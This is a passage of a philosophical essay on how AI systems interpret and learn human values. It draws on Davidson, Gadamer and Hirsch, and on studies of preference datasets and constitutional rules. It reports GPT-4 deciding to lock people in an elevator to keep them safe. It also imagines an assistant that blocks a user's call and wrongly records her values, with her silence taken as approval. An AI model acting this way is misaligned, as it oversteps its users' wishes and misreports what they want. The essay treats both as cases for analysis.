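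A defender of charity can reply that people may sensibly ask whether they are wrong about everything and learn from philosophy that they are not. But this reply requires showing that people's beliefs are mostly true, and Davidson's argument shows, at most, that an interpreter has to treat a speaker's beliefs as mostly true when judged against her own. If the interpreter is badly wrong about the world, she may attribute the same errors to the speaker and count them as truths.

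McGinn proposes that an interpreter should work out a speaker's perceptual experiences before his beliefs and meanings. Suppose a man looks at a straight stick standing in water. An interpreter who knows that the stick looks bent to the man can attribute to him the false belief that it is bent. This challenges the last step of Davidson's argument, because it lets the interpreter begin without assuming that the speaker is mostly right.

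It is less clear that an interpreter can work out experiences first. Elliott explains that, for Lewis, a state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. But the state must also lead to suitable beliefs and behaviour, so an interpreter has to work out experiences and beliefs together. And even if McGinn's method works for sticks, it doesn't help much with values, because the host and the interpreter can see the same guest and the same armed men without learning from this how much honour matters.

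### Whether charity makes foreigners too familiar

A common worry about charity is that it turns anything unfamiliar in other people's values into something the interpreter already believes. Interpreting the host as meaning "heaven" would do this if he does not care about heaven. A traveller who always chose the more familiar reading might come home reporting that everyone she met agreed with her, even if each choice looked reasonable on its own.

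Davidson answered that people can recognise a disagreement only against a background of shared belief. If the interpreter thought the host was wrong about what guests, doors and deaths are, she would have no reason to think his sentence was about giving up a guest. Davidson used a similar argument in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973) against the idea that truth is relative to a way of conceptualising the world. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains that he linked different conceptual schemes with languages that nobody could translate into each other. He thought that an interpreter who can make no sense of what a creature does and utters has no grounds for saying it has beliefs, and that one who can make sense of a good deal of it has found beliefs they share.

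This answers someone who claims that the host lives in a different world, about which the interpreter can know nothing. It does not answer the milder complaint about the traveller, because people who share many beliefs can still hold different views about honour. An interpreter who needs to agree with the host about doors can easily assume that she also agrees with him about dying, but Davidson's argument about shared belief gives her no reason to assume that.

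### Whether there is anything left to get wrong

If two interpretations fit all the evidence there could ever be, one may still ask which of them is correct. Quine's answer was that there is no fact of the matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the view as holding that nothing objective in the world can decide between rival translations. Peña (1988), in *Indeterminacy of Translation as a Hermeneutic Doctrine*, draws the consequence that disputes about how to read a text are empty, since correctness depends only on which manual a reader has chosen. (He contrasts this with Hans-Georg Gadamer's view that a reader's own outlook helps to give a text its sense.)

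Davidson agreed that several interpretations could be equally good, but he still thought there was such a thing as meaning, which he took to be the structure that the best interpretations share. Choosing between these interpretations is then like choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures.

McGinn's *Determinacy of Translation* describes a speaker whose word "rabbit" switches rapidly between meaning a rabbit and meaning an undetached rabbit part, perhaps because a mad scientist is manipulating his brain. He assents to the same sentences throughout, so no observer notices. If this is possible, some facts about meaning are not revealed by assent. A follower of Quine would deny that anything in the story amounts to a change of meaning, so the example mostly makes the disagreement clearer.

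Lewis's later view lies between these positions. He took beliefs and desires to be real inner states that cause behaviour, and identified them partly by the role such states typically play in other people. Karl might therefore believe that he is a fool and want to be famous, even though the best interpretation of Karl in isolation would not include that belief or desire. An interpretation could fit everything Karl would ever say or do and still be wrong about him, because the evidence also includes his brain and how similar states work in other people.

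A learner imposes content on a person only if the person does not share it. If two interpretations fit all possible evidence equally well, and no further fact could make one of them correct, then there is no fact about which one's content the person shares. A learner that picks one may be choosing arbitrarily, but it is not imposing anything.

Few real disputes about values are ties of this kind. In a tie, both interpretations must fit everything the person would say and do in every situation, and a learner never has more than a small part of that evidence. Ana's twelve Sundays leave her wishes open, but what she writes on the thirteenth may settle them. "Honour" and "heaven" both explain why the host refused, but they make different predictions about what he would do if he lost his faith, so an interpreter who treats them as equivalent, like two temperature scales, has given up too early.

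On this view, if fitting a person's behaviour is all that matters, "Kasparov was trying to lose" is as correct as "Kasparov was trying to win", as long as we also assume that his planning reverses his aims. Davidson and Lewis can reject this because they count charity or humanity among the things that make an interpretation correct. On their accounts, some of what an interpreter adds helps make the interpretation correct, so adding it is not in itself a distortion.

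So it matters whose values the standard includes. If it included only the interpreter's, "heaven" could be the correct reading for her, while a neighbour who shares the host's values could just as correctly choose "honour". Elliott takes Lewis's common values to be those of human beings in general, which better allows for the host's values, since many people have thought some things worth dying for. On that view, an interpreter who rules out "honour" because she would never die for it herself is applying the wrong standard. If the host loses his faith but still refuses to give up his guest, an interpreter who keeps insisting that he is thinking of heaven is imposing her values on him.

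## Prejudgement, the author's meaning, and the application of principles to cases

An interpreter who doesn't know a people's language has to assume they share some of her beliefs before she can translate what they say. In *Truth and Method* (1960), the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer made a related claim about readers who already know the language. He argued that they always bring expectations about a text's subject and about what its words are likely to mean, and that they could not read without them. He called these expectations *Vorurteile*. Translators usually write "prejudices", but "prejudgements" is closer, because in German law *Vorurteil* can mean a court's provisional ruling before its final one.

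Gadamer's field was hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, which grew out of methods for reading scripture, law and the classics. He blamed the Enlightenment for the idea that all prejudgements are bad and that a careful reader can set them aside. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, applies his view to AI and concludes that no system can be neutral. Her example is society's condemnation of human trafficking, a bias that few people would want to remove from a system. The example shows only that some prejudgements are worth keeping, and Gadamer accepted that others mislead. He thought readers could tell which were which only by reading.

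A language model's prior may not be a prejudgement in Gadamer's sense. *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) reserves understanding for people, who have a history and are responsible for their interpretations, and treats a model's output as a candidate reading for people to assess. This caution seems sensible, but a prior can distort Ana's meaning whether or not the model understands her.

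### Reading a poem of eight lines

Readers need some idea of a whole text to understand its parts, but they can get that idea only from the parts. This is the hermeneutic circle, which Razeghi places at the centre of the work of Friedrich Schleiermacher, a founder of modern hermeneutics. William Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal", published in 1800, is short enough to illustrate the circle.

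The speaker says at the start that a slumber sealed his spirit and left him without human fears. A reader who expects a love poem will take the slumber for contentment. The woman he describes seemed "a thing that could not feel / The touch of earthly years", which sounds like a compliment to her youth.

The second stanza opens with "No motion has she now, no force". She is dead, and the reader has to reinterpret the earlier lines. The slumber now looks like a failure to notice that she could die. "Thing", which seemed a figure of speech, is now a plain description. The compliment about her not aging is now literally true, because the dead don't age. The mistaken first impression was useful, since a reader who knew from the start that she was dead would have had no false comfort to lose.

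In the last two lines, the turning earth carries her round with its rocks, stones and trees. The American critic Cleanth Brooks found horror in this, because she has become as inert as a stone. The English critic F. W. Bateson found consolation, because she has joined the life of nature. Each can reread the poem and make every line fit his reading. So the circle corrects some prejudgements, such as the expectation of a love poem, but a reader's beliefs about rocks and trees can stay the same however often he rereads it.

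Gadamer thought readers also assume, until the assumption fails, that a text is coherent and that they can learn something true from it. This assumption resembles Davidson's principle of charity. It does not help us choose between the two interpretations of the poem, because both make the poem coherent and both attribute to it a view of death that a sensible person might hold.

### Whether the author's meaning settles the question

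The American critic E. D. Hirsch discussed these two interpretations in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), where he argued that a text has one meaning, the one its author gave it. He distinguished this from significance, which is how the meaning relates to something else, such as a reader's life or a later event. If the poem matters more to a reader after a bereavement, on Hirsch's view only its significance for her has changed. He made the same point about authors who turn against their early work, arguing that they can reject it only because it still means what it did when they wrote it.

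Hirsch argued mainly from the fact that critics disagree and plainly think they can be wrong. If a poem meant whatever each reader's outlook made of it, Brooks and Bateson would not contradict each other, and neither could be wrong. He concluded that critics need a standard that does not vary with the reader, and that only the author's meaning provides one.

Since both interpretations fit the words, he looked for evidence about Wordsworth. At the time of the poem, Wordsworth tended to write about all of nature, even rocks, as if it were alive, so Bateson's interpretation is more probable. A newly discovered letter about the poem could reverse that conclusion.

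Emilio Betti, an Italian legal scholar, had already made a similar case. He held that readers must draw the meaning out of a text rather than bring their own to it, and he complained that Gadamer gave no way to tell a correct interpretation from an incorrect one. Gadamer replied that he was describing what happens whenever anyone understands something, not proposing a method. This doesn't really answer the complaint, because even if everyone reads the way Gadamer describes, some readers still get the text wrong, and Betti wanted a way to tell which ones.

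Hirsch is right to look for the author's meaning when the aim is to learn values. Someone who wants to know what Ana values needs to know what she meant by "I should call my father", whatever the sentence may come to mean to other people. But Hirsch's test also supports Gadamer's view that interpretation starts from prejudgements. To choose between Brooks's and Bateson's readings, Hirsch relied on beliefs about Wordsworth and on the belief that poets usually write in character. He accepted that interpretation begins with guesses, and claimed only that readers can test them afterwards.

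### What a tradition can hide

Readers get most of their prejudgements from a tradition, and Gadamer thought traditions deserved some trust. The German social theorist Jürgen Habermas objected in 1967 that language is also a means of keeping people in power. A tradition may therefore contain distortions that nobody inside it notices, and reading more from the same tradition won't reveal them.

Lockwood recounts an example from the philosopher Miranda Fricker that fits this objection. In the 1960s, women faced sexual harassment at work but had no words for it. A very sympathetic reader of office letters from the period might conclude that the women were putting up with friendly teasing, as many people at the time would have said. A language model trained on the same letters would be prone to the same mistake.

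Habermas took psychoanalysis as his model for a better method. An analyst has a theory of how people come to misunderstand themselves, and uses it to explain what the patient cannot. Gadamer replied that critics of a tradition still speak its language and rely on other parts of it. The women who named sexual harassment, for example, combined two existing words and appealed to existing ideas about fair treatment. Gadamer also asked who had appointed the critic as society's analyst. Patients go to an analyst for help, but someone who treats fellow dinner guests as patients is no longer having a conversation with them.

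Habermas is right that agreement within a tradition is weak evidence. But Gadamer's question about the analyst suggests an opposite danger: an interpreter with a theory of hidden distortion can treat every denial as a symptom, like the biographer who took each modest line in a diary as proof of concealed ambition. Fricker's example avoids this danger because the women came up with the new description themselves.

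### Understanding a rule and applying it

Older writers on hermeneutics treated application as a separate step after understanding. Gadamer argued that it is part of understanding, and took the judge as his model. He also used the example of an order. A soldier who can repeat an order word for word but does not know what would count as carrying it out has not understood it.

Suppose Ana tells an assistant, "Don't interrupt me on Sundays unless it's important", and her father calls on Sunday afternoon. To know whether to put him through, the assistant has to know what counts as important in her life, which it can't learn by paraphrasing her rule.

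Betti objected that a legal historian can understand a repealed law without applying it to anyone. Gadamer answered that even the historian has to work out what the law required in the cases of its time. This reply is fair, but it weakens his claim that understanding a rule requires applying it. If applying a rule to imagined cases is enough, then understanding it means knowing a good part of what it requires, and a person can know that and still be unsure about a new case. For example, Ana's assistant may understand that a fire is important and a parcel isn't.

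Hirsch held that people usually mean a type of thing rather than a list of examples, so an author's meaning can extend to cases the author never considered. In one of his illustrations, a man says that nothing pleases him as much as Beethoven's Third Symphony, and a friend asks whether it pleases him more than a swim on a hot day. The man answers that he meant works of art. He hadn't thought about swimming, but the type he meant excluded it. Similarly, Ana may have meant a type that includes her father's calls or one that excludes them, even though she wasn't thinking of him.

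Developers of language models face this problem whenever they write principles for a model to follow. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that a clear principle can still leave open which features of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle, and how to weigh it against others. If so, somebody or something has to supply the missing judgement, and a list of principles does not show who or what supplied it.

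*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 controls an elevator and is instructed to follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. The prompt described a lockdown during a deadly epidemic and a couple who insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 answered that it should lock them in the elevator to keep them safe. When a later message said that some time had passed, it let them out, saying that keeping them there would now do more harm than good. GPT-4 had to weigh the law's two prohibitions against each other without any help from the text. This single dialogue shows little about how often such things happen.

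### Twenty-one principles and two datasets

Discretion is the room that a stated principle leaves to whoever applies it. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured discretion in data that developers use to train models. The data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer labelled by a human annotator. They tested 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from a research group at Peking University.

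Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so Buyl and colleagues borrowed 21 principles, such as being helpful, avoiding harm and protecting free speech, from a separate project on public input into AI. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which answer in each pair better followed each principle, or whether the principle favoured neither. The results fall into three groups.

- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
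- Conflict: at least one principle favours each answer. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, for instance, while "See a doctor" does more to refer the user to an expert.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| Consensus pairs in which the annotator chose the other answer | 28.9% | 14.4% |

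The principles did not settle which response was better in about half the pairs in HH-RLHF and about three fifths of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Even where the principles agreed on a response, annotators often chose the other one. In each dataset, only about a third of the annotators' choices matched a response the principles agreed on.

Buyl and colleagues call a choice against a consensus of principles "arbitrary", which seems too strong. The annotators had never seen these 21 principles. A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 favor neither answer, and each principle favored neither answer in more than half of all pairs. An annotator who chose the other answer may have been careless, or may have cared about something not on the list.

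A further difficulty is that the consensus comes from GPT-4o, which labelled the answer each principle favoured. When asked which answer was better overall, GPT-4o went against the consensus in less than 1% of pairs, compared with 9.3% on HH-RLHF for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this is largely agreement with its own labels. As Buyl and colleagues acknowledge, deciding whether an answer endorses cruelty also takes some judgement, so the consensus already contains some of GPT-4o's discretion.

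When two desirable qualities conflict, the annotators' choices show which they cared about more. In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. The first answer asks how the user wants to persuade the friend, and the second asks what the user understands about how believing in God can be good for the friend. GPT-4o judged the first more helpful and obedient, and the second more balanced and less harmful. The annotator preferred the second.

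Buyl and colleagues calculated a priority for each principle from many such cases, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. The HH-RLHF annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle prevailed in every conflict. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came last, as one would expect in a dataset about avoiding harm.

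The researchers then compared these rankings with those of models by counting the share of pairs of principles that a model ranked in the opposite order. Unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs. Reward models that the researchers trained on HH-RLHF differed from the annotators on 14% and 21% of pairs. Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B, two language models trained with those reward models, differed on 71% and 44%, slightly more than before the training.

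This suggests that annotators' priorities can get lost between a reward model and the language model that learns from it. However, the Llama model went against the consensus about two thirds of the time, which is worse than chance, so it may simply have handled the test badly. The test also asked the language models to choose between two answers, whereas their training had rewarded them for writing good ones.

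### What a test on fixed answers can miss

Razeghi uses that last difference to argue that a test showing a model two existing answers cannot reveal how the model would respond to an unclear request. The model might apply its principles by asking a question, answering tentatively, refusing, or offering something more limited.

The formal version compares the average loss, a measure of how badly the answers fail, on the model's own answers with the average loss on the fixed ones. If the loss ranges from 0 to L, then:

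|loss on own answers − loss on fixed answers| ≤ 2 × L × TV

TV is the total variation distance between the two collections of answers. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of answers, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a model asks a clarifying question 30% of the time, the fixed answers never include one, and the two collections are otherwise as similar as they can be. Then TV is 0.3 and, with L = 1, the formula allows the results to differ by up to 0.6. Because this loss is never negative, they can differ by at most half that, or 0.3.

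The bound gives the largest possible error, not the likely one, and it holds for any test on fixed answers, whether or not the test involves principles. Razeghi notes that the result is about distributions and does not model interpretation. Here it shows that a model could match the annotators' labels well and still apply the principles in ways that nobody has examined.

Razeghi's use of the discretion study is less convincing in one respect. He describes choices against a consensus as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles, but the people who made those choices had never been shown the text. Their choices show instead that a list of principles, however reasonable, can be a poor description of the judgements a model learns from.

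### Five models judge the same rules

He and colleagues studied discretion when the judges did see the rule. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Anthropic used such rules in a method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model uses written principles to criticise and compare answers. Five openly available models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule.

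For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One requires a response to clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires a response to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

A likely reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If a user asks for a soup recipe, the response won't recognise anybody's rights, and the judge has to decide whether that breaks the rule. He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI has no explicit step for checking whether a rule applies to a case.

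He and colleagues also wrote twelve instructions for interpreting rules, based on principles American courts use to interpret statutes. One tells the judge to read the rule narrowly, by its text, and another to read it broadly, by its purpose. Omitting these instructions did not make the models neutral. All five leaned towards the broad reading on average, though most leaned towards the narrow one on a few rules, such as one against offending non-western cultural traditions.

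Giving all five models the same instruction usually helped them agree. For the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. Many different instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

Rewriting the rules had a larger measured effect. Here the judge was a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which applied each rule twelve times, once under each instruction. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all twelve verdicts agree, about 0.41 if they split eleven to one, and 1 if they split evenly. Another model proposed new wordings and kept those that reduced disagreement. The results come from 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

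| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | Discourage and oppose | Not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation, property | Respect | Not infringe | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | Respect | Contain nothing that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimize overall threats | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
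| Long-term risks | Minimize | Prioritize actions that reduce the risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people checked the revisions, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning for these five. But the first three rules have changed from duties into prohibitions. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so it arguably fails the original rule, but it plainly passes the revised one. The judge may have become more consistent because the new rule requires less. Entropy is also low when every verdict is the same wrong one, and He and colleagues accept that consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

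Consistent verdicts from one model under twelve instructions also do not show that different models would agree. The five models disagreed about the equality rule in more than 85% of conversations, yet the rule was among the most stable when Qwen2.5-32B applied it, with verdicts that barely changed between instructions. Most of the disagreement about that rule probably comes from what each model learned in training, and choosing a narrow or broad reading does little to change that.

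### When the author left the case open

These studies show that whoever applies a principle adds something to it. Whether the addition is an imposition depends partly on whether the author had a view about the case. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that every rule has clear cases and doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car. Hart thought that the law has no answer in doubtful cases and the judge has to make one. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed. He held that there is usually an answer that best fits the principles behind the law, and that judges should look for it.

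If Ana has no view about whether her father's calls count as important, the assistant has to choose, as Hart's judge does, and it imposes nothing on her by choosing. But she may have a view that she never mentioned. She has spent twelve Sundays writing about her father, so Dworkin's advice to look further seems right here, and the assistant could ask her if it was in doubt. She might also have told it to use its own judgement. She would then have accepted in advance that some of the content would come from the assistant, though presumably not without limits.

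The choice becomes more serious if the assistant treats it as a fact about Ana. Suppose it blocks the call and records that she does not consider her father important. That may be wrong, but blocking the call has prevented her from giving the evidence that would correct it. She doesn't know that he rang, so she has no reason to object, and the assistant may take her silence as approval.

Preference labels create a similar problem. In the example about atheism, the dataset records which answer the annotator preferred, but not why. If the people who wrote the principles later explained that a user's wishes should have come first in such cases, nobody could tell from the labels which ones to change. A system imposes something on those writers if it learns to treat the annotator's choice as what the principles require and keeps it after they have said otherwise, even though the annotator imposed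 nothing by making a reasonable choice in an open case.

The user in that example also has values, and the people who wrote the principles cannot decide what those values are. Developers may decide that a model should raise the benefits of religious belief with anyone who wants to argue a friend out of it. That decision limits the help the user gets, for good reasons or bad, but it doesn't attribute any values to the user. If the model instead gives the same answer because it has inferred that the user would want to protect the friend's faith, it has made a claim about what the user values, and the user's next message may show that the claim is false.

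## The categories into which a learner sorts values

A learner can report only the values it has labels for. Suppose Ana writes to a friend, "I turned down the job in Lisbon to look after my father, because I couldn't have lived with myself otherwise." A learner with only the labels "family" and "career" would report that Ana put her family first, but would leave out that she couldn't have lived with herself otherwise. More labels would help, but people who study values have drawn up quite different lists.

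### One sentence under three schemes

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Schwartz identifies ten values that he says people in all cultures recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. A textbook table, Macmillan's *Ten Cross-cultural Values, Ranked by Importance*, defines benevolence as protecting the welfare of people "with whom one is in frequent personal contact". The table lists "honoring parents and elders" under conformity.

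A learner could file Ana's sentence under benevolence, if she was thinking of her father's welfare, or under conformity, if she was thinking of what people expect of a daughter. She used to call him about once every six weeks, which might count against benevolence. With either category, the learner can then compare Ana with anyone else it has sorted the same way.

Neither heading covers being able to live with herself. Suppose Ana adds that nobody expected her to stay, and that a nurse would have looked after him better. This is evidence against both headings, but the learner still has to choose from the ten. Because none of them fits, it may impose on her a value she doesn't hold, even if it responds to her evidence as well as its list allows.

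Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed to compare moral outlooks, began with five headings: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Ana's sentence could go under care, loyalty or authority. Using any of these headings records that she saw the choice as a moral one. Schwartz's list doesn't show this, because it also includes pleasure and power. But moral foundations theory has no heading for the job she gave up, because wanting to work in Lisbon isn't a moral concern.

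As a bare preference, the sentence becomes "looking after her father > the job in Lisbon". This records exactly what she chose and what she gave up, without any guess at her motives. But like a bare reward function, it leaves out her reasons, so it doesn't help predict what she would do if her brother offered to move in with their father.

There is a good case for a fixed list of values. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) says that most surveys ask about attitudes in separate areas such as religion, politics and work, which produces a piecemeal picture. It proposes using Schwartz's ten values in every country. However, the values need not be divided into ten. *VALUENET* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calls that division "an arbitrary convenience" and mentions a later version that divides the same range into 19.

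Qiu and colleagues' own dataset shows how a list of values can shape the evidence. To teach chatbots about values, they searched a large collection of everyday situations for keywords connected with each of the ten values, and found 21,374 situations. A situation that involved some other value could be included only by accident. Four workers judged whether each situation would promote a given value, hinder it, or have nothing to do with it, and they agreed 64.9% of the time. The researchers kept situations on which at least three of the four agreed, and in one version of the dataset they also included those with less agreement, labelled "unrelated". A model trained on that version learns to treat a value as irrelevant when people disagree about whether it is at stake.

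### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "brave" and "dignified" thick concepts, because they both describe and evaluate something. Someone who calls a joke cruel is criticising it and telling you that it hurt somebody. Thin concepts such as "good", "right" and "better" evaluate without describing much.

Suppose Ana's father says he would rather have a nurse wash him, because it would be undignified for his daughter to do it. A learner with a thin vocabulary might record that being washed by Ana is bad, with a value of −5. That number doesn't help predict whether he would mind if Ana shaved him, cut up his food, or answered the doctor's questions for him. Someone who understands "undignified" can make a decent guess about each.

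Assigning a number to a value may also change the value. If being washed by Ana counts as −5 for her father, a good dinner worth 6 makes up for it. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, quote Immanuel Kant's view that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while dignity is above all price. A learner that puts dignity and dinner on the same scale assumes that Ana's father disagrees with Kant, when he may agree.

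R. M. Hare thought that a thick word such as "cruel" could be split into a description and a separate verdict, perhaps "deliberately causes pain" and "that is bad". If so, a learner could store the two parts separately and lose nothing. John McDowell doubted that the descriptive part could stand alone. A dentist may deliberately cause pain without being cruel, and someone who leaves a dog chained up all summer may be cruel without intending any pain. The description would need another clause for each exception. McDowell argued that someone who didn't see the point of objecting to cruelty might be unable to tell which new cases people would call cruel.

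A learner trained on text can avoid this problem by keeping the word, but thick words express the outlook of the people who use them. Describing Ana as "dutiful" praises her in terms she might reject. Thin words are useful when outlooks differ. The man who refused to hand over his guest and the interpreter who would have handed the guest over can both ask whether honour is *worth* dying for, even if only one of them would naturally call the refusal honourable.

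Defining a thick word correctly is also not enough. In 2023 and 2024, Khamassi and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. All three systems explained correctly why a policeman in nineteenth-century South Africa might have violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off the pavement. The researchers then tried four scenarios in which a value such as dignity was at risk but the question didn't mention it. Of the twelve results, one was a clear success and two were mixed. Current models are several generations newer, so this is weak evidence about them. The test is still sensible, because people who understand dignity notice threats to it without being prompted.

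### An audit of 94 papers

Much research on aligning AI with human values doesn't define values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four influential papers on training models with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of the researchers annotated each paper using 13 questions, such as whether it defined values and whether it treated them as preferences or principles. Each question had two possible answers, plus "not applicable".

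- 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values.
- 82% used preferences in place of values, and 9% used principles.
- 87% used some form of utility maximisation, whether or not they said so.
- 91% did not specify whose values they meant.
- 66% gave a thin account of values, and 3% gave a thick one.

"Thick" has a different meaning here. For the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who is the source of this usage, a thick account describes people's actions in their social setting. The annotators agreed on this question only 52.8% of the time, so the last two percentages are not very reliable. They agreed more often about whether a paper defined values (75.1%) and whether it relied on preferences or principles (85.5%). Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen figures they list average 70%.

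The 82% figure also depends on where the search began. All four starting papers are about learning from people's preferences, so papers that cite them are more likely to use preferences too. A researcher can use preferences without confusing them with values. Smart and colleagues themselves quote a passage from one of the starting papers explaining that its method aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its labellers and researchers, rather than with "human values" more broadly.

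The researchers nearly missed their main finding because of their own categories. The first draft of their questions didn't ask whether a paper defined values, since they assumed papers on value alignment would. They added the question after noticing how few did.

### The case against treating preferences as values

Smart and colleagues started from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which argues that preferences leave out too much to represent values. A preference only ranks two options. It may mean that a person tends to choose one, likes it more, or judges it better overall, but it never includes the reason. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a learner without those reasons will have difficulty extending the preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.

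Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that inverse reinforcement learning usually adds up separate rewards for each step, which makes it hard to represent the value of keeping a promise. Ana's dinner with her father on Tuesday gets the same reward whether or not she promised to be there, unless the learner's description of Tuesday includes the promise. Somebody therefore has to have thought of promises in advance.

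A utility function, which gives a number to each whole outcome, can handle promises. But it assumes that people can always compare their options. For any two options a and b, exactly one of these must be true:

u(a) > u(b), u(a) = u(b) or u(a) < u(b)

Suppose that before she decided, Ana could not say that Lisbon (a) was better than staying (b), or that it was worse. A utility function then has to make them equal. Now the employer offers another €20 a month. Lisbon with the extra money (a⁺) is better than Lisbon without it, so:

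u(a⁺) > u(a) = u(b)

Ana should now prefer to go if the two options were equal before. If she is still just as torn, they were not equal, and no utility function can represent her view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each option several scores instead of one. A learner could then score career and family separately, and leave two options unranked if each is better in one respect.

One proposal is to model a decision in three stages. A person judges the options separately by concepts such as kindness or beauty, weighs these judgements against each other as far as possible, and then decides. Its proponents think language models could supply approximate meanings for the concepts, since these models have learned how people use the words.

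The case for using preferences is stronger than critics sometimes allow, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede several parts of it. Mathematicians have proved that a utility function can represent any ranking that meets certain consistency conditions, whatever the person cares about. So using one does not imply that people want only money or pleasure. A utility function is also much more compact than a list of every comparison a person might make, and such a list would give little guidance in new situations. Values can also appear in the function as features, with one weight for family, say, and another for career.

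A defender could add that Ana's reasons would show up in her preferences if the learner asked about enough cases. It could ask whether she would have stayed if her brother had moved in, or if nobody had known of her choice. Recording only her answers might even be safer than interpreting her motives, because the learner would have fewer chances to attribute its own ideas to her.

This last point is serious, but the learner has to describe the cases before Ana can compare them. Someone would think to ask what she would do in secret only if they suspected that reputation might matter to her. Preferences therefore work best when everyone knows the options in advance. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists school choice and kidney exchanges among the systems that model values as preferences. A school system can place children well by asking families to rank its schools, without knowing why they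 prefer one to another. But an assistant that helps Ana care for her father will keep encountering options that nobody has asked her to rank.

### Drawing the categories from the text

A learner can look for categories in what people write instead of starting with a list. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) trained language models to extract three kinds of statement from a paragraph: claims of fact, judgements of quality, and claims about what people should do.

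The method was applied to interviews with mothers in India about why a woman might give a newborn colostrum, the first breast milk, or cow's milk instead. The extracted judgements included that colostrum is "dirty" and that cow's milk is "clean". Schwartz's list would probably class mothers on both sides under benevolence, since they all want healthy babies, and so would not show their disagreement. A health worker who wants to talk to them needs to know that colostrum is judged "dirty", a thick word.

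To test the method, two judges rated themes extracted by human annotators and by models, without knowing which were which. The models did about as well as one of the two annotators and worse than the other. The judges did no better than chance at guessing whether a person or a model had extracted the themes. Friedman and colleagues still warn against attributing the extracted values to a text's author, who may not have intended them.

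This approach still uses prior categories. The researchers chose their three kinds of statement after studying the questions in an existing survey of values. *Full-Stack Alignment* also objects that unstructured text, though richer than preferences, lacks an account of what a value is or how values are related.

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, applied the bottom-up approach to 5,728 dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option in one to four words, in this case "fulfillment" and "stability", which produced 2,288 different values. An algorithm grouped values with similar meanings, GPT-4o named the groups, and the researchers repeated the process until four groups were left.

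Values lose much of their detail as they are grouped into broader categories. "Perseverance in Love" becomes "Loyalty in Relationship", then "Commitment", then "Benevolence & Connection". That last category could cover both staying with a difficult husband and organising a street party.

The other three groups are "Exploration & Growth", "Security & Stability" and "Achievement & Impact". Chen and colleagues point out that the four groups correspond to the four broader groups into which Schwartz sorts his ten values. This gives his theory some support, but less than it seems to, because the researchers set the number of groups at four, and GPT-4o, which named them, was probably trained on a lot of text about Schwartz.

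They then asked three language models to choose between the options, and all three favoured growth over connection. This result depends on how good GPT-4o's labels are.

### Approving a label and choosing one

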